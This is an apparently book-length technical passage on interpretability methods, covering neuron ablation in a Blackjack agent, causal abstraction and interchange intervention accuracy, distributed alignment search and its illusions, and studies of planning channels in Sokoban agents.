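Ablating a neuron can change both an agent's next action and its return over an episode, and the sizes of these two effects can differ greatly. If removing neuron 13 makes the Blackjack agent stick on a 6 against a nine, its average return from that hand falls by 0.25. But the agent is dealt that hand only about once in 730 games, so its average return over all games falls by only 0.0003. If the games were dealt separately for each network, a researcher would need about 60 million games with each to detect this difference. In the earlier corridor example, a single changed action makes the agent lose its whole return.

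Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, measured return after setting blocks of neighbouring neurons to zero for whole episodes. They trained agents to swing up a pole on a cart, swing up a pendulum, and balance a pole that starts upright. In the balancing task, removing up to half of the first hidden layer generally made no difference. In the cart swing-up task, removing only neurons 100 to 119, 5% of the layer, made the agent fail. Some ablations in the swing-up tasks increased the return.

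Meyes and colleagues suggest that the harmless ablations removed spare or redundant neurons, and that the beneficial ones removed neurons competing with others. Return alone can't confirm either explanation. The ablated network may have chosen different actions and then corrected its errors, since a balancing agent can push the pole back when it starts to tilt. This correction would rely on feedback from the environment and wouldn't require any redundancy in the network.

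Two measurements would help tell these cases apart. The first is to run the ablated network on states recorded from the intact agent's games and count how many actions change. The second is to have the ablated network play its own games and measure its return. If many actions change but the return doesn't, the agent is recovering from its errors or the changed actions matter little. If neither changes, the neurons are unnecessary in those states, at least while the other neurons remain.

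*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) gives a good example of an episode-level control. Its agents have a memory and usually needed about 250 steps to settle on a solution. When the researchers started an agent with the memory state from a successful run, it needed only about 50. Randomising the memory dimensions their analysis had picked out brought this back to about 250, while randomising all the other dimensions left it at 50.

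### MechaRule: rules for when a neuron matters

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, use ablation to connect symbolic rules to neurons. Their method, MechaRule, describes a neuron's effect directly, with a rule for when removing the neuron changes the outcome, whereas Jiang and colleagues' formulas describe when a neuron fires.

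They tested three language models on arithmetic and on jailbreaking, where a prompt tries to get a harmful answer out of the model. The method has four steps:

1. Learn a rule that separates the model's successes from its failures, using conditions such as "the result is between 175 and 200".
2. Use a fast estimate of influence to choose candidate neurons. (These are individual numbers in the output of a layer.)
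3. Replace whole groups of candidates with their means. Discard groups with little effect and keep splitting the others in half until single neurons remain.
4. For each neuron found, learn a rule that predicts on which prompts its removal changes the outcome.

Testing neurons in groups saves a lot of work, but strong neurons can mask weaker ones. Sovrano and colleagues call this *overtopping*. Ablating one group of 475 neurons together cut accuracy to 1% or less on arithmetic problems that the model normally got right. Ablating just one neuron from the group cut it to 3% or less. Ablating either of two others alone left accuracy between 85% and 98%, but the group result could not have revealed these smaller effects.

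The researchers also ablated every candidate neuron separately in some settings to see how many the search had missed. MechaRule needed about 2% as many ablations as this exhaustive check. It found 129 of the 133 neurons whose removal changed the outcome on at least half of the prompts, but only 447 of the 791 whose removal changed it on 20% to 30% of prompts. A list of neurons from this kind of search therefore includes most of those with the strongest effects but misses many with weaker ones.

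Masking can happen in Blackjack too. On a 6 against a nine, hitting leads sticking by 0.25. Removing neuron 13 is enough to make the agent stick, so removing neuron 17 as well would not change the action. If neuron 17 contributes 0.12 there, as it does on a 15, removing it alone would not change the action either. Neuron 17 would look irrelevant in both tests, although it may decide the action on the 15.

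As a control, Sovrano and colleagues shuffled the labels before learning the first rule, so that it was wrong on purpose. The method still found 124 neurons with accurate rules on new prompts, compared with 399 when it started from real rules. Real rules clearly help, but grouping the prompts by similarity, without any rule, produced 342, so most of the method's success doesn't depend on starting from a correct symbolic account.

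The number of neurons found also depended on the replacement value. For arithmetic in the largest model, MechaRule found 135 neurons with rules when it replaced each neuron's value with its mean at the current position in the answer. It found only 50 when it instead used whichever of the neuron's actual values was closest to its overall mean. Some of the 135 may therefore have had an effect only because the replacement values were unnatural, but the two methods also differ in whether they take position into account.

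For the same model, every correct arithmetic answer became wrong after the removal of at least one of the 135 neurons, and 72.8% of the wrong answers became right. Each answer had 135 chances to change, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. Sovrano and colleagues claim only that the neurons are necessary under ablation, not that they are sufficient. Even if removing neuron 13 stops the Blackjack agent from hitting on a 6, researchers would still have to switch the neuron on in another hand to learn whether it can make the agent hit.

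## Replacing neuron values: interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention* gives a neuron the value it takes in one state while the network processes another. For example, the Blackjack agent sticks on a 17 against a dealer's nine, and neuron 13 is inactive. Suppose a researcher gives the neuron its value from a hand of 6, where it pushes toward hitting by 0.94. Sticking leads by only about 0.13 on the 17, so the agent should now hit. This swap tests whether neuron 13 is sufficient for hitting on a 17.

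Swaps can also test a whole symbolic account, provided the account predicts the result of each one.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. They treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. In the network, or low-level model, the variables are neurons. The algorithm, or high-level model, has a few named variables. A high-level model based on neuron 28's formula would have two rules:

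- HIGH is true if the player's sum is 17 to 21.
- The action is "stick" if HIGH is true, and "hit" otherwise.

An *alignment* links the two models by giving each high-level variable its own group of neurons and a way to translate their values into the variable's value. Here neuron 28 alone represents HIGH, which is true when the neuron fires. The two Q-values represent the action, which is the one with the larger Q-value. The alignment ignores the other 63 neurons in the layer.

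The algorithm is a faithful abstraction if, for every intervention i that the alignment can translate,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

τ translates neuron values into variable values, and ω translates an intervention on neurons into one on variables. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change first and then making it in the algorithm. For example, switching on neuron 28 in a hand of 14 translates to "set HIGH to true". The algorithm then sticks, so the network must stick too.

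Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the input triangle–triangle, triangle–square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In square–triangle, triangle–triangle, only the second pair matches, so the answer is also "false". The intervention runs the network on the first input but gives the neurons that represent the first check their values from the second input. Both checks now give a mismatch, so the answer should be "true", which neither input produces by itself. Copying the second input's answer would give "false", so a success is good evidence that the network represents the first check separately. The researchers built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm and confirmed with code that every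 such swap gives the predicted result.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

An interchange intervention runs the network on a *base* state b, but replaces a neuron's value with the one it takes on a *source* state s. An arbitrary number may have no meaning in the algorithm. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explain in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that values taken from real inputs avoid this problem, because the input and the algorithm together determine their meaning.

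*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = (1/|P|) · Σ 1[ N(b; n ← n(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s)) ]

The sum runs over P, the set of base–source pairs tested. N is the network's action on b when neuron n is set to its value from s. A is the algorithm's action on b when the matching variable V is set to its value from s. The bracket is 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same state, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals action agreement.

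### Blackjack swaps by hand

Let the base be (14, 9, 0) and the source (20, 9, 0). HIGH is true in the source, so the algorithm predicts that the agent will stick. Setting the replacement value c in the ablation formula to the neuron's output in the source state gives the new D (the Q-value of sticking minus that of hitting).

On a 14 against a nine, hitting leads by about 0.11, and neuron 28 outputs 0. Its output in the source is 2.044, and its weights favour sticking by 0.214, so

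new D = −0.113 + 0.214 × 2.044 = 0.324.

The agent should therefore stick, as the algorithm predicts. This prediction rests on the same assumptions as the ablation estimates, but it tolerates large errors in the Q-values. It fails only if the network's Q-value for hitting on this hand exceeds its Q-value for sticking by more than 0.44, about four times the exact lead.

In the reverse swap, the agent holds the 20 and neuron 28 gets its value from the 14. The algorithm predicts a hit, but the neuron's output only drops to 0, as in zero ablation, and sticking still leads by 1.17. So neuron 28 can be sufficient for sticking on a 14 without being necessary for sticking on a 20. The algorithm correctly predicts the action in only one of the two swaps.

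Jiang and colleagues write that neuron 13 detects weak hands, "driving the agent to Hit". When the agent holds a 17 against a nine, replacing the neuron's value with its value from a hand of 6 should make the agent hit. But on a 20, sticking would still lead by 0.67 after the same swap, so whether the neuron drives the action depends on the hand.

Neuron 17, whose formula is "the dealer shows 7 to 10", allows a test like the one with shapes. A good player hits on a 15 against a nine and on a 6 against a five, but sticks on a 15 against a five. If the agent holds the 15 against a nine and the dealer variable takes its value from the 6 against a five, an algorithm with separate variables for the hand and the dealer's card predicts that the agent will stick, although it hits in both original states. If neuron 17 carries the dealer variable and is inactive against a five, the swap would move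 D from −0.07 to about 0.05. That is too close to zero to predict the action, so someone would have to run the network.

### Filling in the whole table

Two or three swaps are too few to judge an algorithm. The next table gives the predicted D when neuron 28's value is swapped among four hands, all against a dealer's nine and without a usable ace. Each row is the hand the agent holds, and each column is the hand that supplies the neuron's value. A positive D means the agent sticks. The neuron's output on a 17, about 0.5, comes from the earlier straight-line estimate, and the table assumes that the neuron outputs zero on an 11.

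| Base hand | Value from 11 | Value from 14 | Value from 17 | Value from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.59 | −0.26 |
| 14 | −0.11 | −0.11 | about 0 | 0.32 |
| 17 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.61 |

The algorithm predicts hitting in the two columns for 11 and 14 and sticking in the other two. It is right in 9 of the 16 cells and wrong in 4, and the remaining 3 are too close to call. The IIA is therefore between 56% and 75%.

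That range overstates how well the algorithm predicts the network's behaviour. In eight of the cells, the base and source have the same value of HIGH, so the algorithm predicts no change of action. Even if the neuron had no effect on the action, the algorithm would be right in all eight and score 50%. In the other eight, the algorithm predicts that the action will change, and it is clearly right only once, when a 14 receives the value from a 20. These informative swaps need a separate score, and the rest can serve as controls.

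The 280 states form 78,400 base–source pairs, but a researcher would need to run the network only 280 times, recording D and neuron 28's output each time. Because the neuron feeds directly into the Q-values, the ablation formula then gives the result for each pair. HIGH differs between base and source in 36,000 pairs. In a network that always sticks on 17 or more and otherwise hits, a neuron with no effect on the action would score 54%, which is the baseline for comparison.

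In the test network suggested earlier, two neurons match the same formula perfectly, but only one can affect the action. That neuron's IIA would be 100% and the other's 54%, so IIA can distinguish neurons that formula matching can't.

Even an IIA of 100% does not fully describe a neuron. Network A has a neuron that detects high hands, and network B has one that detects low hands. If each neuron outputs a constant value whenever it fires, both networks score 100% for HIGH, because an inactive neuron in B can represent "true". Under causal abstraction, the two networks therefore count as the same algorithm. Identifying which hands make the neuron fire still requires looking at its activations.

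### Searching for a direction

A larger network may spread one variable over many neurons, in which case swapping any single neuron could fail even if the algorithm is right. A *distributed* interchange intervention swaps activity along a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons:

new h = h(b) + [v·h(s) − v·h(b)] v

h is the list of the layer's neuron outputs, and v is a list of weights, scaled to length 1. The product v·h is the weighted sum of the outputs. If v is 1 for neuron 28 and 0 for every other neuron, this is the ordinary swap. Researchers can also swap several perpendicular directions at once.

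Researchers often find the directions with *distributed alignment search* (DAS). The symbolic algorithm supplies the correct output for each swap, and training adjusts the directions until the network's outputs match. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used DAS on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, as it performed the task of classifying whether a price fell between two limits. They found that its internal activity aligned well with an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit. This was early evidence that the method could work on models far larger than the toy networks used before.

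But the search can find a direction that reveals very little. In the last hidden layer of the Blackjack network, the action depends on a single weighted sum of the 64 neurons, where each neuron's weight is its output weight for sticking minus its output weight for hitting. Swapping along that direction gives the base the source's D, and therefore the source's action. If the network sticks on 17 or more and otherwise hits, the algorithm with HIGH scores 100% regardless of what the individual neurons encode. The result would show only that the layer determines the action, which is true of any last hidden layer. A useful search would examine the first hidden layer, or look for a variable other than the action, such as the strength of the dealer's card.

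### Combining several algorithms

An intermediate IIA is hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm could describe the network correctly on most inputs or misleadingly on all of them. Pîslar and colleagues address this by assigning different inputs to different algorithms.

They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Their candidate algorithms differ in what the network has computed by a given layer: none of the sums, the sum of one particular pair, or the total. They used DAS to look for each quantity in each of the 12 layers. They could find the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, every algorithm except the one with the total was only partly accurate. They call that one trivial because it doesn't specify any intermediate steps.

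At layer 7, they scored every pair of inputs for each algorithm. A pair gets 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in only one, and 0 if it fails in both. The Blackjack hands of 14 and 20 would get 0.5. For each algorithm, they looked for a large set of inputs whose average pair score met a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest set to its algorithm and repeated the search on the remaining inputs. They assigned any inputs left at the end to the trivial algorithm.

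The *strength* of the account is the share of inputs assigned to non-trivial algorithms. Requiring higher accuracy usually lowers the strength, and assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect accuracy with a strength of zero. At thresholds from 0.9 to 1, the combinations had greater strength than any single algorithm.

This measure of strength also needs a baseline. In a Blackjack network that always follows the rule "stick on 17 or more, otherwise hit", HIGH is false in all 180 states with hands below 17, so no swap among them should change the action. Even a neuron with no effect would pass every test on these states, and the account would have perfect accuracy and a strength of 64%.

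The same problem affects the paper's second task, which has 64 inputs made of true-or-false statements. At perfect accuracy, single algorithms covered at most 50% of the inputs, while combinations of two reached 75% in one case and 88% in another. Two directions with no effect could also reach 75%, by covering half of the inputs and then half of the rest, so only the 88% result is clearly above that baseline. Requiring each set to contain many swaps that should change the output would fix the problem.

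### Dormant pathways

A direction found by training may change the output in the predicted way even though the network does not normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network with one input x has three hidden neurons and no ReLU:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is *disconnected*, because its outgoing weight is 0. The second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output, but its value is always 0.

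With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, giving the third neuron its source value changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap also succeeds, although neither of the first two neurons carries the signal in normal operation. The first neuron's value differs between the two inputs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the second neuron, which can affect the output.

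Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence in which John gives something to Mary, and it has to supply her name. Each swap used a second sentence that introduces the two people in the opposite order, and was meant to make the model answer "John". DAS found directions in one layer of neurons (an MLP layer), to which earlier work had attributed no significant role in this task, and in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for "Mary". A fall of more than 100% means that the preference reversed.

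| What the researchers swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

When the researchers removed the part that can't influence the output, most of the effect in the MLP layer vanished, as expected of a dormant pathway. Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained after the same removal, and the researchers consider that direction faithful after further tests of its role.

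In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the three-neuron example, because rotating the axes used to describe the hidden layer can turn the suspicious direction into the one that carries the signal. But they argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model. The dispute is therefore partly about whether components such as layers and neurons have a special status, and anyone who makes a claim about neuron 28 already assumes that individual neurons do.

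Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general check: comparing the effect of swapping along a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state. They prove that when the state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. The sum is exact in the three-neuron example because it is linear. Swapping the whole state raises the output by 4. The third neuron contributes 4, the suspicious direction contributes 4, and the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, contributes −4. A part can therefore raise the output more than the whole does if the other parts together lower it. The most effective single direction here would raise the output by about 8.3.

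Some training objectives keep rewarding larger effects and so favour such directions. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, and trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of producing the largest possible effect. Across fourteen models, this brought the learned effect just before the output from far above that target to close to it.

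By this standard, even the direction in GPT-2's residual stream has an inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for swapping the whole layer. The direction may still be correct, but the excess is not evidence of how strongly the network uses it. IIA can hide this excess because it counts only whether the output changed to the predicted one. Researchers should therefore also report the change in D for each learned direction and compare it with the change from swapping the whole layer.

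### Mappings that fit any algorithm

DAS uses linear directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complicated mappings between neurons and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the mapping, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
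- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Intuitively, if each Blackjack hand produces different activations, a flexible mapping can identify the hand from them and assign the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can set the activations to ones that make the network give the required output. The mapping itself is then computing the algorithm, and the network could be computing its answer in some other way.

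The researchers also tested whether training can find such mappings. With a flexible mapping, they reached over 80% IIA on the shape-matching task in a network with random weights. On the task of naming the person who receives something, they reached 100% IIA in Pythia language models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so the experiments go beyond the theorem's last condition. However, IIA for one deliberately odd algorithm stayed near 50% with every mapping they tried, so training may be unable to find a perfect mapping even if one exists.

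Restricting the mapping to linear functions helps. In the largest Pythia model Sutter and colleagues tested, IIA with a linear mapping rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while IIA with the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. They think this intuitively favours linear mappings but say they can't justify the preference formally. IIA with linear mappings also sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy, so linear mappings may learn part of the task too.

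Testing on new inputs is another safeguard, but its usefulness depends on how much they differ from the training inputs. The flexible mappings worked on unseen sentences but failed when the test sentences used names not seen in training. For Blackjack, it would also help to hold out whole groups of hands and repeat the search on an untrained network, as suggested for formula matching.

This objection hardly affects the swaps of neuron 28. They use a simple mapping, "HIGH is true if the neuron fires", which came from matching activations, without any training on the results of swaps. Choosing one neuron from 64 leaves some room for a lucky fit, but far less than training a second network to translate. But testing one neuron may miss a variable spread over several.

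### Causal models of a policy's return

The same test of consistency under intervention can apply to a whole policy. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Kekić and colleagues treat the states, actions and rewards of an episode as the low-level causal model. They randomly change the agent's actions during the episode and record how the total reward responds. They then learn a much smaller high-level model that explains this response. Training favours a model that responds to interventions in approximately the same way as the full system.

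They prove that for a certain class of nonlinear causal models, exactly one solution satisfies this demand perfectly. This matters after Sutter and colleagues' result because it rules out equally good but conflicting accounts. However, the proof covers only that class, and a real robot and its surroundings may fall outside it. In experiments on artificial causal models, a pendulum and a robot that plays table tennis, the method uncovered behavioural patterns, biases and ways the policies failed.

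In Blackjack, a similar experiment would occasionally force the agent to take the other action. When the dealer shows a nine, forcing a hit on a 20 would reduce the agent's winnings far more than forcing a stick on a 15. A small model of such effects could identify which decisions the agent's winnings depend on.

But the intervention happens after the network has chosen its action, so it can't test whether neuron 28 encodes high hands, whether the neuron makes the agent more likely to stick, or whether other neurons matter more. The method would also learn the same causal model for networks A and B, because they act identically.

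## Several tests on one network: where they agree and where they conflict

The fullest example of combined evidence in reinforcement learning comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. Two studies used probes, ablation, steering and direct reading of the weights to test the symbolic account that the network stores a plan of its future moves and acts on it.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a small grid with walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires looking many moves ahead.

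Both studies examined agents that use the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) design, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and a *channel* is one of these numbers taken across all the squares. The network updates each square's numbers from those of the square and its eight neighbours, using small grids of weights called *kernels*. It runs through its three layers three times before every move.

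DRC agents have no built-in simulator of the game, so they are *model-free*. They still solve more levels when they can compute for a few steps before moving, as one would expect of an agent that plans.

The two studies used separately trained networks, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first tested encoding. For each square of the board, they defined one concept as the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and another as the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept takes the value up, down, left, right or "never".

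They then trained *linear probes* to predict these values from the network's memory. For each of the five values, a probe computes a weighted sum of the 32 numbers stored for a square, then picks the value with the highest sum. A probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute the answer itself. The probes trained on the network's memory did far better than similar baseline probes trained on the raw observation of the board.

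The baseline probes took only one square as input, or nine in a larger version. Beating them shows that the network has gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored it in a form that predicts future moves. This result doesn't show that the network uses the information, and a good formula for a neuron has the same limitation.

The stored predictions also changed the way a plan would. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation. In the puzzles they inspected, paths seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

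For the causal test, Bush and colleagues used steering. A probe has a list of 32 weights, w, for each value of a concept. Adding that list to the memory of a square should make the network represent the square as having that value:

new memory of the square = old memory + w.

The intervention tests used levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. Each intervention added the weight vector for "never" at squares on the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. It succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the two routes were for the agent, and in another 200 they were for a box. The control interventions used random vectors of similar magnitude.

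| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations over five random probes, and they are very large. For the agent's route in layer 3, an average of 27.8% with that spread means that at least one random probe succeeded in at least 69% of levels. These levels offer only two routes, so almost any disturbance on the short one may send the agent down the other, and part of the 98.8% could come from this effect. The result for box routes in layer 3 is more convincing because random probes hardly ever succeeded there.

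An intervention counted only if the agent finished the puzzle, which a badly disrupted network would rarely do. But each set of 200 levels provides fewer than 200 independent tests, because it consists of 25 designs in eight orientations.

### Finding the plan in single channels

A probe mixes all 32 channels, so it can't show which of them matter. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of another DRC network by hand and found that many could be interpreted individually. For example, strong activation on a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there.

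They labelled 59 of the 96 as *path channels*: 20 for the movement of boxes, 10 for the movement of the agent, and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, 8 hold the agent's next action, 8 mainly mark where the targets are, and 21 have no pattern the researchers could describe.

The next question was whether the network needs the path channels. Setting a channel to zero throughout would also remove what the network computes from the current board, so the researchers erased only what the channel had carried over from the previous step. They report the drop in the share of medium-difficulty levels solved, relative to the intact network:

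| Channels erased | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row controls for the number of channels erased. Erasing 59 channels could do more damage than erasing 37 simply because there are more of them, but when equal numbers are erased, losing path channels still does about four times as much damage. The intact network solves about 77% of such levels, so even without the memory in its path channels it would solve roughly a third, presumably because it can rebuild part of its plan from the board at every step.

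The researchers then changed channels according to their labels to make the agent choose a different action. They tried this on 10,000 recorded moves and included probes for comparison.

| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
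| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation but not a causal one, because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The figures for the agent's movement support this conclusion, but for boxes the channels outperform the probe by less than four percentage points, and the margins of error overlap.

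### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Ablation and steering show that the plan matters, but not how the network makes it. To find out how, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the kernels that connect the path channels. In the "box right" channel, one kernel copies activation one square to the right, which extends a path forward from a box, and another copies it one square to the left, which extends a path backward from a target. Weaker kernels pass activation to channels for other directions, so the path turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

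Walls add negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path. This erases a dead end and lets another route develop. When two directions compete for one square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one dominates.

Weights have an advantage over recorded activations because they are the same for every input, but they need simplifying too. The pattern is clear when the researchers average many kernels, but most of the individual "box down" kernels they display don't match the ideal version.

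Judging by its kernels, the network has no direct measure of route length. It favours the route whose two ends meet first, which is usually the shorter one, so an observer would say that it prefers short routes. To separate these explanations, the researchers took a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and wrote partial plans into the network's memory, leaving two squares missing from each route. Both routes connected, and the network chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger. When the long route had three squares missing and the short one had two, it chose the short one. The test covered only one level, but the result contradicts the observer's explanation.

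The researchers tested whether negative values cause the network to erase dead ends, using moves from 512 levels. If they do, making those values positive should stop the erasure. This happened in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold moves more than about ten steps ahead, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold nearer moves. The researchers attribute the lower figure to negative values in the second group also serving other functions, such as settling competition between directions. They expect that filtering out those cases would raise the figure.

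Another test used boards larger than the 10 by 10 ones the network was trained on. The network could solve one puzzle at 20 by 20 but not at 40 by 40, because the activations faded as the path grew longer. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by a constant made the activations last longer and let the network solve the 40 by 40 version. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but according to its appendix, 1.2 solved the level and 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop, so 1.2 is probably correct.

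The repair supports the diagnosis that fading activations were the problem. It is weaker evidence that the path channels alone carry the plan, since scaling only their kernels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that update the memory. The network's last stage also can't handle large boards, so the researchers replaced it with a probe that predicts the network's next action with 77.9% accuracy.

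Finally, the researchers looked at four more networks trained from different random starting points. All four contained path channels and kernels that extend paths, and most showed the competition between directions, which makes it unlikely that the first network was a fluke. The researchers labelled these channels automatically, with a method that reproduced their hand labels only moderately well (an F1 score of 73.7%). They checked the labels and weights but didn't repeat the ablations or the steering.

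### What the account leaves out

The 21 unlabelled channels may contain part of the plan, although Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as "not very useful". The evidence comes from their own regressions, which predicted each channel's activation from the current board alone and then with the agent's future moves added. Adding future moves raised the average correlation about as much for the unlabelled channels (from 0.16 to 0.40) as for the 29 combined path channels (from 0.23 to 0.48). Ablating only the 21 unlabelled channels would show whether the network uses that information.

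They may also explain some of the 10.5% drop, although there are other possible explanations. In their notes, the researchers describe one target channel as "very important" because ablating it changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels. This channel is one of the 37 that are outside the plan according to the account.

Taufeeque and colleagues say agent-movement channels scored only 53.2% because the test included moves on which the agent was pushing a box, and these channels affect the action only when it isn't. This explanation is plausible. If the channels do nothing during pushes and otherwise work as often as the box channels do, pushes must make up about 38% of the recorded moves. If they work every time the agent isn't pushing, the share must be 47%. Counting the pushes, or scoring the other moves separately, would be an easy way to settle the question.

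The account doesn't explain some of the agent's behaviour. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, turns to another, and then returns to the first to save steps, and the researchers don't yet know what makes it switch. Moving the agent by one square can also change its plan for no apparent reason.

### When two tests disagree

Two sound tests of the next-action channels seem to contradict each other. Steering these channels changes the agent's move almost every time, but ablating the group they belong to reduces the number of solved levels by only 10.5%. The results are compatible because the ablation erased only what the channels carried over from the previous step. The network recomputes the next action before every move, so these channels can control the action without needing any memory.

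The gap was even larger for probes of the agent's movement, which redirected the agent in over 90% of Bush and colleagues' levels but changed its action in only 20.7% of Taufeeque and colleagues' trials. Both the networks and the tasks differed. Bush and colleagues changed several squares, maintained most of the changes at every step, and used levels designed to have two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change one action in an ordinary level, where the agent might have been in the middle of pushing a box.

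The studies also differ on where to intervene. Each layer has two stores of memory, the cell state and the hidden state, and Bush and colleagues steered the agent through the cell state. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step reduced the solve rate by 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left no level solved. Both results can be right, because each layer computes its hidden state from its cell state, so changing the cell state also changes the hidden state. The cell state can therefore be a good place to steer the agent even if the network carries most of its plan between steps elsewhere.

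In all three cases, the tests disagree because they measure different things. The same issue arose with neuron 28 in the Blackjack network, which can be sufficient to make the network stick with one hand without being necessary for it to stick with another.

### Why criteria rank explanations differently

Shanklin and colleagues' work on measures of faithfulness gives this problem a general form. They study explanations that score the importance of input features or select the features that mattered, and they write each measure as

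faithfulness(e) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], taken over comparisons ω.

Here e is the explanation. A comparison ω pairs the original input with a changed one, such as the same input with two features removed. The assessment ℓ measures how well the model's response fits the explanation. The aggregation 𝒜, usually an average, combines the assessments into one score. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form.

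Their proof that measures can conflict uses a model that scores 20 when all four of its features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations that each assign importance values to the four features.

| Importance values | Top two features | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
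|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, yet keeping its top two features and removing the other two gives a score of only 1. Features 3 and 4 seem unimportant when removed separately, but removing both lowers the score by 19 points. The measures disagree because the features interact and the measures test different combinations of them.

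The measures can disagree without two of them being wrong, because they may test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be accurate about the model doesn't settle what the explanation means. "These two features are important" could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. We can judge whether a measure is right only after deciding which meaning is intended, and that depends on the explanation's purpose.

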